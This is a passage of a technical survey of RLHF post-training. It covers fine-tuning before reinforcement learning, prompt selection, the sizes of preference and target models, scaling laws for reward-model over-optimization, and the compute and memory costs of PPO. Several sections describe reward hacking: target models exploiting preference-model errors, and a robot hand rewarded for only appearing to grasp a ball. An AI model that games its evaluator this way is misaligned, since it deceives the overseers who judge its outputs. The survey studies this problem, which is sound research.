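| 2 passes | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partly reversed | – | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The version with more fine-tuning performed better than the other before reinforcement learning but worse after it. The entropy figures suggest why. If the model had only two options for each token, an entropy of 0.184 would mean giving the less likely one about a 4.5% chance, and 0.024 would mean about 0.4%. With eight responses per prompt, such rare alternatives seldom appear, so the responses differ too little for reinforcement learning to have much to select from.

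For the last row, the team averaged the overtrained weights with the original model's and restored a small number of neurons to their original values. This version scored worst of the three at first and best at the end. But the 32 passes were deliberately extreme, and the effect was smaller in a second test with Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks, where the final averages were 53.8 after moderate fine-tuning and 52.5 after excessive fine-tuning.

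Overtraining is a further concern in RLHF because the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model. In the two-option example, an even split between the tokens has a KL divergence of about 0.9 from the moderately trained model and 2.1 from the overtrained one, so the same penalty setting restricts an overtrained model much more.

### Why the best fine-tuned model may be the wrong one

The scores can mislead for reasons other than overtraining. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), fine-tuning on varied examples without repetition gave a score about 5% lower than fine-tuning on repeated data, but about 6% higher after reinforcement learning. *SignalReasoner* (2026), a small model for wireless-signal maths, likewise did noticeably worse when reinforcement learning started from the final fine-tuned checkpoint instead of an earlier one.

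Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reinforcement learning fixed and varied the fine-tuning objective. On logic puzzles, the objective that gave Qwen3-1.7B its best score before reinforcement learning gave the worst score afterwards. Coverage, meaning success over many attempts, did not reliably predict the final ranking either, so it is not enough on its own for choosing a checkpoint.

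They blame a mismatch between the two stages. A model usually learns from solutions that another model wrote, and then has to learn from its own. Some of the borrowed solutions continue in ways that it would almost never choose, so it learns to start down paths that it can't follow. Their remedy weights the loss on each token by how plausible the rest of the solution is for the model in training. Leaving out some adjustments for stability, the weight for token $t$ is

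$$G_t = \prod_{j > t} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{source}}$ the model that wrote the solution. If the source model would finish the solution this way 72% of the time and the model in training 9% of the time, the token counts for one eighth as much. In the most favourable case on the puzzles, accuracy after reinforcement learning was 38.3%, compared with 13.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

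Other remedies aim to keep more variety during fine-tuning. The usual loss rewards a model for moving all its probability to the one answer in the data, even when others would be just as good. *SED-SFT* (2026) adds a term that discourages this where several continuations are reasonable, and *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) trains on several different solutions to the same problem. The model's strength after fine-tuning also matters. In the experiments of *PriFT* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning left a weaker model that gained a lot from reinforcement learning, while an existing alternative left a stronger model that gained less. *PriFT*'s own method, which uses the pre-trained model's probabilities to guide fine-tuning, gave the best final results overall.

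The safest test is to run a short stretch of reinforcement learning from several fine-tuned checkpoints and compare the results. This takes more compute than comparing the checkpoints directly, and even a short run may favour a checkpoint whose performance levels off early. For preference training, the comparison should also use human judgments, since the score from the preference model could rise because of errors in that model.

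### Random rewards on narrow and broad prompts

The prompts determine which of a model's behaviours training acts on. The clearest demonstration comes from experiments with rewards that contain no information. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that random rewards could raise the maths scores of Qwen models, but not those of other model families. Clay and colleagues suspected the result depended on the prompts as well as the model. They gave each response a random reward between 0 and 1 and compared a narrow set of 100 maths prompts with a broad set of 10,000.

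With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the narrow set reproduced the improvement. The broad set, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, hardly changed one maths score and lowered another. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did badly with both sets. The narrow set cut its accuracy on grade-school maths from 86% to about 32%, but lowered general knowledge only from about 65% to 62% and instruction-following from 79% to 77%. The broad set, which mixed maths, code and instructions, eventually made all three scores collapse.

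Clay and colleagues attribute this to the starting model's tendencies. A model samples its most likely responses most often, so random rewards reinforce them most often. Training on a narrow set makes the model more likely to do what it already tended to do, which helps only if those tendencies are good and otherwise hurts. This explanation is incomplete because likely responses also receive below-average rewards more often. According to the policy-gradient formula, rewards unrelated to the responses have no effect on average. The change must therefore come from accumulated chance or from details of the algorithm, such as clipping.

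It is also hard to say how much of the result is due to breadth itself. The narrow sets are smaller, so training repeats each prompt far more often, and for Qwen the two sets also differ in subject. Still, a higher benchmark score after training is not enough to show that a reward was informative. A control run with random scores would help show how much a preference model contributed.

### Choosing prompts by difficulty

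With informative rewards, the main question about a prompt is whether its responses will differ in quality. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and an all-or-nothing checker scores $G$ responses, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

When a model generates eight responses to a problem, the chance that they include both correct and incorrect ones is 99% if it solves the problem half the time, 57% if it solves it 10% of the time, and 8% if it solves it 1% or 99% of the time. Methods that compare responses in a group therefore mostly waste computation on very easy and very hard prompts. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that their model always solved and, in most stages, those that it never solved.

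A problem's difficulty depends on the model, so developers can't simply reuse another team's selection of problems, and the right selection changes during training. Cai and colleagues measured difficulty again in each round, sorting problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them. They began with a wide range of problems and moved towards harder ones as the model improved. Training only on problems that the model could not solve in 256 attempts would have produced mostly groups in which every attempt failed.

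This filtering matters to the dispute over new abilities because the prompts that a model never solves are the ones that would require something new. A developer who removes them makes it more likely that training will only improve reliability. Setting some of them aside for supervised examples or partial credit, as Cai and colleagues did, seems better than discarding them.

This method is harder to apply to preference scores. Developers could keep prompts whose responses receive widely varying scores, but Razin and colleagues found that a wide spread doesn't guarantee better responses if the preference model is inaccurate. Before filtering by spread, it would make sense to have people compare some of the responses and check that the scores agree with their judgments. Rufus-Air's varied and complex prompts, for instance, failed because the preference model could not judge the responses.

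### Prompts from real users

Selecting prompts that are easy to learn from can also make a training set less representative of real use, since users write vague requests, refer to earlier messages and ask for things that no checker can grade.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of that mismatch. That would require training the same target model with the same preference model on two sets of prompts, one from real users and one not, and then having users judge the results. Clay and colleagues' run on ChatGPT conversations used the prompts closest to this experiment, but its rewards were random. InstructGPT's advantage over models trained on public task collections suggests that realistic prompts matter, although those models had not gone through reinforcement learning.

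The evidence is also mixed on how far the effects of training spread. OLMo 3's losses on the narrow set stayed mostly within maths, which suggests that training on one kind of prompt may do little for another. Yet Rufus-Air lost some coding ability when its developers trained it on a flawed set of conversations. Developers therefore can't assume that improvements will extend to users' requests, or that damage won't. They could test both by keeping a sample of real requests out of training and having people compare responses to them.

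## Experiments on the size of the two models

In 2022, the two leading companies chose different sizes for their target and preference models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT target models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all using a single preference model with 6 billion. Ouyang and colleagues report that a 175-billion-parameter preference model might have predicted people's choices better, but that its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model. Using preference and value models of that size would also have greatly increased the compute that PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter preference models produced target models that were just as good.

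Anthropic trained seven preference models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. For helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons therefore improved accuracy about twice as much as doubling the parameters. The pattern was less regular for other data, such as OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Accuracy is also only part of what matters, because a target model in training keeps moving towards responses unlike those that people compared.

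### Checking one preference model with another

To test how well preference models withstand over-optimization, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a preference model on each. They used the first to train a target model and the second to check the results. If the target model learns to exploit quirks that the first preference model picked up from its half of the data, the second should not reward them. The two preference models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores, a sign of over-optimization.

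The team ran this test on target models of all seven sizes, first with a 52-billion-parameter preference model for each, then with one the same size as the target. Training with the smaller preference models eventually gave poor results when scored by a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the other half of the data. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger preference models are more robust.

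This conclusion is plausible, but the test has some weaknesses. The smaller target models were often unstable in training. Their responses were also unlike those that all the preference models were trained on, because nearly all the training comparisons involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models. In addition, a 52-billion-parameter preference model used for evaluation might favour target models trained with another preference model of the same size.

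The test also misses any error that both preference models learn from their halves of the data. In an example written by Anthropic's researchers, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one response the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search, while in the other it gives a confident, detailed explanation with mistakes. Anthropic's preference models strongly preferred the second. If both models in the test favor confident detail in this way, their scores can rise together while the answers get worse. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors make the test inconclusive.

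### The score and the square root of the KL divergence

During much of training in Anthropic's runs, the score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size $\delta$ in the target model's probabilities. The score changes roughly in proportion to $\delta$, because the starting model is not already at a maximum of the score. The KL divergence grows with $\delta^2$, because it starts at its minimum, zero. The gain in score is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

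Suppose the target model is equally likely to give the Ramaphosa and Zuma responses, which score 2 and 1. Moving to a 60:40 split raises the average score by 0.1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.020. Moving to 70:30 doubles the gain to 0.2 but gives a divergence of 0.082, about four times as large.

When the same preference model scored target models of different sizes, the lines relating score to divergence were roughly parallel. Bai and colleagues suggested that developers could therefore train a small target model to predict how a larger one will do. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the score at a given divergence.

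Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit of this kind for a simplified model of training. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a KL divergence of $K$ and any positive number $t$, the average gain in quality is then at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

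Minimizing this over $t$ gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a divergence of 8 at most four. Real training can fall well short of this limit, since the preference model's score may keep rising after quality stops improving.

### A large model in place of people

Measuring when quality stops improving would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. They treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality of a response. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then used each small model to improve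 the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter target model, with either PPO or best-of-N sampling. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small preference model's own score kept rising. In the paper's example, the riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter preference model picked "A sponge". Choosing from 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The preference model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 responses, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored highly. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

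With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ mainly sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly errors in the preference model reduce the gain as the target model moves further away. Each method has its own values of both. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which means choosing from about 1,400 responses. Halving $\beta$ would double the peak gain. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$.

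Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same gain, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization for both methods.

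The fall in the gold score says something about the kind of error involved. If a preference model's score were the true quality plus random noise, and both followed normal distributions, the share of each gain that was real would be

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, quality would rise half as fast as the score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the preference model's training data. For example, if longer responses were always better in the training data, a preference model might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

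### What changes the curves

With larger preference models, the peak came later and was higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of preference model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. These results support Anthropic's finding that larger preference models are more robust.

More labeled comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, preference models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

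The size of the target model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter target started with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although one might expect the larger target to find the preference model's errors sooner. The gap between the preference model's score and the gold score was also similar. The experiments covered only two target sizes, so they are weak evidence of a general rule.

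Leaving out the separate preference model does not prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences replacing the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

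### How many comparisons support how much training

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a much larger gold model, a 70-billion-parameter preference model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. They trained Qwen3 preference models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the gold model's choices, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

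The highest gold score each preference model could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 brings as much improvement as going from 10,000 to 300,000. For the smallest preference model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, but $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain even though the diminishing returns are clear. The pattern persisted when the team added enough noise to change about a third of the choices.

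Their theory also gives a limit on how far the target model should move. With $p$ for the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the second term, increasing it further cannot raise this limit, and it gives the target model more opportunity to exploit errors. Multiplying the number of comparisons by ten raises the second term by only about 2.3, so a developer who collects more data can optimize somewhat further, but not in proportion to the data.

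The theory treats the quality of every response as independent, so comparing two responses provides no information about a third. Real preference models, however, do learn about a response from similar ones. The experiments used only best-of-N and a reweighting of existing responses that approximates the optimum of RLHF. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula by training a target model or using human choices.

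### Larger target models and diminishing gains

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested target and preference models from the GLM family with roughly 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They trained the preference models on people's choices and on labels marking answers to maths and coding problems as right or wrong. A 9-billion-parameter target model had an average score of 50.7 on five tests before PPO. The table gives its average score after PPO.

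| Preference model | Four responses per prompt | Sixteen responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The larger preference model added a modest 1.2 points with four responses per prompt, more than the 0.7 points from using sixteen responses with the smaller one. Most of the benefit of extra responses came from increasing the number from one to four. Best-of-N results improved much more than PPO results did, so PPO was not giving the target model all the improvement that the preference model made possible.

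The larger preference model helped on reasoning tests, but the smaller one produced better results on AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well responses suit people's preferences. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted noise in the human choices. For ordinary RLHF, this result is more worrying than one would expect from the average, because preference models are meant to judge such preferences.

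The size of the target model had a clearer effect. With a 32-billion-parameter preference model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter target to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger target gains less from the same preference model. One explanation is that a small preference model cannot detect improvements in a much larger model's responses. But gains also shrank as the target grew when the preference model had 200 billion parameters, so this can't be the whole explanation. Larger models also start with higher scores, which leaves less room to improve.

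Later experiments with other rewards suggest that this isn't a general limit of reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models on maths and found that larger ones learned more from the same data or compute, although the advantage of extra size levelled off. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned faster than models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and its lead widened during training. When only complete success was rewarded, the smallest model struggled to make early progress. Larger models may have succeeded more often at the start, giving training more successful attempts to reinforce.

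These results come from different tasks and mostly smaller models, so they don't overturn those of Hou and colleagues. But they make the preference model a likely cause of the shrinking gains, as Hou and colleagues suspected. A program that checks answers is just as accurate for a strong model as for a weak one, but a preference model is worse at telling responses apart when they are good.

### Preference models larger than their targets

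Some developers now use a preference model much larger than the target, the opposite of what OpenAI did in 2022. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter preference model to train targets with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Scores on ArenaHard, a test of difficult requests, rose by 18.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and 19.2 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger target gained as much as the smaller one, though they are close in size. Coding scores also rose by about 9 to 11 points, which the developers attribute to less repetitive and less long-winded responses.

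Even a preference model of this size did not reward everything the developers wanted. The same two models' scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by 20.8 and 12.4 points. The developers attribute this partly to a conflict between the qualities people like and following instructions strictly. They fixed it with a later training stage that used automatic checks.

Raychev and colleagues varied the size of the preference model in their creative-writing experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter target model, larger preference models that gave only a verdict led to better stories, even beyond the target's size, up to 14 billion parameters. The effect of size was less regular for preference models that reasoned before giving a verdict. Raychev and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove judging is harder than writing. In the POLAR experiments, the larger of two ordinary preference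 models also produced the better target model.

Size may also help when developers repeatedly collect new comparisons and train a new preference model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the benefit of doing this. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

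The extra gain from new rounds is $\beta d \log k$, so they help most when over-optimization is severe. They cannot help indefinitely, because the curve does not hold at very short distances. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran repeated rounds and found that preference models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than those with 70 million. The most reliable method was to combine the comparisons from all rounds and restart the target model from its fine-tuned version each time. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is better evidence that larger preference models help than it is for any particular size.

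Most of this work favours larger preference models, but none of it repeats OpenAI's comparison between 6 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI may well have been right that the larger model brought no benefit in its setup, especially if the value model initialised from it was unstable. But the later evidence counts against assuming that 6 billion parameters are enough in general.

### Gold models and people

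Many of these experiments rely on a gold model, whose scores can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues distinguish two gaps, one between the preference model and its labels and one between the labels and people's intentions. Their experiments measure only the first. In earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, people judging videos of a robotic hand rewarded it for appearing to grasp a ball when it had not. If a gold model makes the same kind of mistake, the experiment will record the deception as an improvement.

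A gold model may also share errors with the preference models it is used to test. Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family for both. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 for the gold model, the smaller judges and the targets. If a whole family overrates long or confident answers, over-optimization on those qualities will be hard to see. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model from a different family, though models from different families can still have similar biases.

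The gold model also has to judge responses unlike those it was trained on. Raychev and colleagues' gold model usually agreed with Reddit votes on human-written stories, but people might not agree with it about stories that a target model writes after hundreds of training steps. Aouad and colleagues added random noise to their gold model's choices, which makes the labels less consistent but doesn't reproduce people's systematic mistakes.

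In one of the few tests with actual people, crowdworkers compared versions of Anthropic's final assistant saved at different points in training. Their ratings rose significantly over training, but by much less than the preference model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the conversations differed. During training, the target model wrote one response to a conversation that other models had helped to write, while in the crowdworkers' test the models being compared wrote every response. When Bai and colleagues had the preference model score the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions were considerably closer to people's ratings. A gold-model experiment that uses the same kind of prompt throughout would miss this problem. Bai and colleagues consider human comparisons of saved versions the rigorous way to test robustness, but developed the split-data test because those comparisons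 are slow and expensive to collect.

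## Measurements of computing cost, and the cost of human labels

A larger preference model increases the computing resources needed for every training step, because it processes every response the target model generates. The size of the increase depends on what else the step involves and on whether one measures operations, memory or time. For example, generating the responses takes about a tenth of the operations in a typical PPO step but often most of the time. Human labels can cost more than all of the computing.

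### Operations per response

When a model reads or writes a token, it uses nearly every parameter once, for one multiplication and one addition. A model with $P$ parameters therefore performs about $2PT$ operations on $T$ tokens. Training on the same tokens takes about $6PT$ operations, because it adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Supervised fine-tuning on one answer therefore takes about $6PT$ operations.

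A PPO step has more parts. The target model generates the response, then usually processes it again to recompute the token probabilities, because fast generation software gives slightly different values from the training software. The table counts this extra pass and the rest of the step in units of $PT$, where $P$ is the size of the target model.

| Part of the step | Four models of equal size | No value model | InstructGPT's sizes |
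|---|---|---|---|
| Target model writes the response | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Target model recomputes its probabilities | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reference model reads it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference model reads it | 2 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Value model reads it | 2 | – | 0.07 |
| Target model update | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Value model update | 6 | – | 0.2 |
| Total | 22 | 14 | 12.3 |

When all four models are the same size, a response takes nearly four times as much compute as a fine-tuning example of the same length. Shrinking only the preference model saves at most $2PT$. OpenAI saved much more because InstructGPT's value model started from the 6-billion-parameter preference model, so it was just as small.

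A large preference model has the opposite effect. When NVIDIA used a 72-billion-parameter preference model to train an 8-billion-parameter target, each scoring pass took $18PT$ of compute, while the rest of a step without a value model takes $12PT$. A preference model that reasons in writing uses even more compute because it has to generate text.

If PPO goes over each batch four times, the updates take $48PT$ instead of $12PT$, and the total rises to $58PT$. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the update, which raises each update from $6PT$ to $8PT$. Leaving out the KL penalty saves the reference model's $2PT$, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. DPO takes $8PT$ per response ($6PT$ for the update and $2PT$ for the reference model), or $16PT$ per comparison.

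Published totals also depend on which computations researchers count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts generation, the reference model's forward pass and the update of the target model, which gives $10PT$ for a method without a value model. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that researchers report how they divide compute among generation, updates and scoring, since two runs with the same total can divide it very differently.

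The $2PT$ rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with sequence length. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that include it. For a model of standard shape whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, this work adds about 3% to the rule's estimate at 1,500 tokens and about a third at 16,000. The rule is good enough for ordinary chat responses but underestimates the computation for long reasoning.

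### Memory

A frozen model needs about 2 bytes of memory per weight, because software stores each weight as a 16-bit number. A model in training needs about 16 bytes per weight. Two hold the weight, two hold its gradient, and the other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the training algorithm uses to choose the size of each change.

With 7 billion parameters per model, the target and value models need 112 GB of GPU memory each, and the reference and preference models need 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, which requires at least four 80 GB GPUs. Without a value model, the total is 140 GB. DPO needs 126 GB, or 112 GB if developers compute the reference model's probabilities in advance. Supervised fine-tuning also needs 112 GB.

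Li and colleagues checked this kind of estimate by freezing a value model with 4 billion parameters. The rule predicts a saving of 14 bytes per parameter, or 7.0 GB on each of their eight GPUs. The measured saving was larger, at 9.4 GB per GPU, because a frozen model also doesn't have to keep the intermediate results that an update needs.

Generation has a memory cost of its own. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the model keeps some results for each earlier token in a cache. In a transformer of the original design with $L$ layers and hidden states of length $d$, a text with $S$ prompt tokens and $T$ response tokens needs

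$$2(S+T)\,L\,d$$

stored numbers. For LLaMA 7B, with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this is about half a megabyte per token. A batch of 128 texts with 1,000 tokens each then needs 67 GB, nearly five times as much as the model's weights. Many newer models use designs with smaller caches.

Models can share weights to save memory. Combining the target and value models into one network with two output layers saves 112 GB and most of the value model's operations. But then every correction to the value estimates also changes the target model, which is why Stiennon and colleagues kept the two separate. Besta and colleagues also describe merging the value model with the preference model.

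Low-rank adapters such as LoRA save even more memory. A single frozen 7-billion-parameter model can serve as all four models, with a small set of added weights each for the target, preference and value models and none for the reference model. If each set has 40 million weights, this takes about 15 GB instead of 252 GB. Adapters reduce the number of operations much less, from about $6PT$ per update to $4PT$, because training no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights but still has to work backwards through their layers. Adapters also don't make generation faster, and all four models have to start from the same weights, so the preference model can't be smaller or come from another family.

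Developers can also move models off the GPU when they are not in use. The preference model is idle while the target model generates responses, so its weights can be kept in the computer's main memory. If the two updates happen one after the other, the most data the GPUs must hold at once falls from 252 GB to about 112 GB. Copying the weights back and forth takes time, however. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes the training of two models for Cantonese, mentions that restarting the generation software and sending it the updated weights added significant overhead.

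Keeping everything on the GPUs can be slower still. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used RLHF programs, verl and OpenRLHF. Training was much slower with OpenRLHF because it could not move weights off the GPUs, which left room only for small batches during the updates.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

A model can process all the tokens of a finished response in one pass, but it has to generate a response one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU has to fetch all the model's weights from memory again.

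A GPU roughly like NVIDIA's A100 can read 2 trillion bytes and perform 300 trillion operations per second. With a 7-billion-parameter model, fetching the weights for one token takes 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so more than 99% of the GPU's computing capacity sits idle.

Generating many responses at once takes much less time per response, because the GPU fetches the weights once for all of them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, measured this with Llama 3.1 8B. With each copy of the model split across two GPUs, adding one token to a single response took 15.4 milliseconds, and adding one token to each response in a batch of 128 took 24.4 milliseconds.

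The advantage shrinks as responses finish. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on maths problems, about 2% of responses ran past 16,000 tokens, so a typical batch of 128 contained two or three of them. Depending on the length limit, the GPUs spent between 46% and 82% of generation time on the last remaining response. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, each GPU's speed fell from 13.7 trillion operations per second at the start to 0.11 trillion near the end.

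Chat responses are shorter but also vary in length. In a million real conversations with language models, Wang and colleagues found that the median response was 378 tokens long and 5% were longer than 1,373.

Li and colleagues measured how much slower writing responses is while training a 4-billion-parameter model on maths with PPO. A typical step took 582 seconds. Their run had no reference or preference model, and each update took $8PT$ operations because the software recomputed intermediate results.

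| Part of the step | Operations | Seconds | Seconds per $PT$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the responses | $2PT$ | 181 | 90 |
| Recomputing the target model's probabilities | $2PT$ | 43 | 22 |
| Value model's reading | $2PT$ | 38 | 19 |
| Target model update | $8PT$ | 160 | 20 |
| Value model update | $8PT$ | 151 | 19 |

Each operation took more than four times as long during writing as during any other part of the step, and those other parts ran at nearly the same speed as each other. A preference model as large as the target model would probably have added about 40 seconds.

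Removing the value model's updates cut the step by 28%, to 421 seconds. However, Li and colleagues first used 901 GPU-hours to train a value model good enough to freeze, although this training also improved the target model. The frozen value model then saved 107 GPU-hours per run.

### Why the reported shares differ

Generating responses took 31% of the time in Li and colleagues' run. Wang and colleagues reported more than 68%, and Zhao and colleagues reported 64% to 82%.

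Much of the gap comes from the value model, which took up about a third of Li and colleagues' step. Without it, generating responses would have taken 46% of the step. They also generated 1,024 responses per step, which kept the GPUs busy, and cut off each response at 5,120 tokens. More than a quarter of the responses reached that limit, so the GPUs didn't have to wait long for a few unusually long ones. Zhao and colleagues generated 128 responses at a time and allowed much longer ones, and the share of time spent on generation rose as they raised the limit.

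*CantoneseLLM v2* reports the share of time spent generating responses in two stages of reinforcement learning on the same two models. In the short first stage, it was 37% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 30-billion-parameter model. In the second stage, it was 81% and 87%. The larger model's responses averaged about 3,700 tokens in the second stage, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time.

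The share of training time spent generating responses varies too much for any figure to be typical. It may be less than a third in a run with short responses, large batches and a full-sized value model, and more than four fifths in a run with long reasoning and no value model.

### Making generation faster

Most developers now generate responses with specialised software, separate from the training software. The two can run on the same GPUs in turn or on different ones. Splitting a model across more GPUs speeds up a single response but slows down a large batch, because the GPUs exchange more data. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the split during each step, once few responses were left to finish, which cut the total time per training step by up to 27%.

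When separate programs handle writing responses and training, the model that writes the responses no longer exactly matches the model being trained. This mismatch matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, because a tiny numerical difference can lead the two programs to use different weights for the same token. DeepSeek's developers recorded which weights were used for each token during writing and made the training software use the same ones, which they found crucial for stable training.

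Another approach is to generate responses and train at the same time. While the training software updates the target model, the generation software keeps producing responses with a slightly older version, so neither has to wait. However, the model then learns from responses that it might no longer write. Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *RLHFless*, cite several studies in which such old responses made training less stable or the final model worse. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a partial remedy, which is to ignore responses with below-average rewards if the current model differs too much from the version that wrote them.

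Scoring can partly overlap with writing without the use of old samples. Besta and colleagues point out that the preference model can score finished responses while the target model is still writing longer ones. They conclude that writing does not have to determine how long a step takes, even though each token always depends on the one before.

Drafting, also called speculative decoding, reduces the number of slow passes through the target model. A small, fast model generates the next several tokens, and the target model checks them all in one pass. With a suitable rule for which of these tokens to keep, responses have exactly the same probabilities as they would without drafting, so drafting doesn't affect what the target model learns.

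In Wang and colleagues' tests, ordinary drafting made generating responses only 1.18 times as fast. The GPUs are already busy at the start of a step, so checking long guesses slows them down, but they have spare capacity near the end. Adjusting the number of guessed tokens to the workload raised the speedup to 1.95 times, and moving unfinished responses from busy GPUs to idle ones raised it to 2.32 times.

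Writing responses faster speeds up a whole training step by a smaller factor. On average, Wang and colleagues' system wrote responses more than twice as fast as verl, but its training steps ran only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. In a run like Li and colleagues', where writing responses takes 31% of the time, doubling the writing speed would make the whole step only about 1.2 times as fast.

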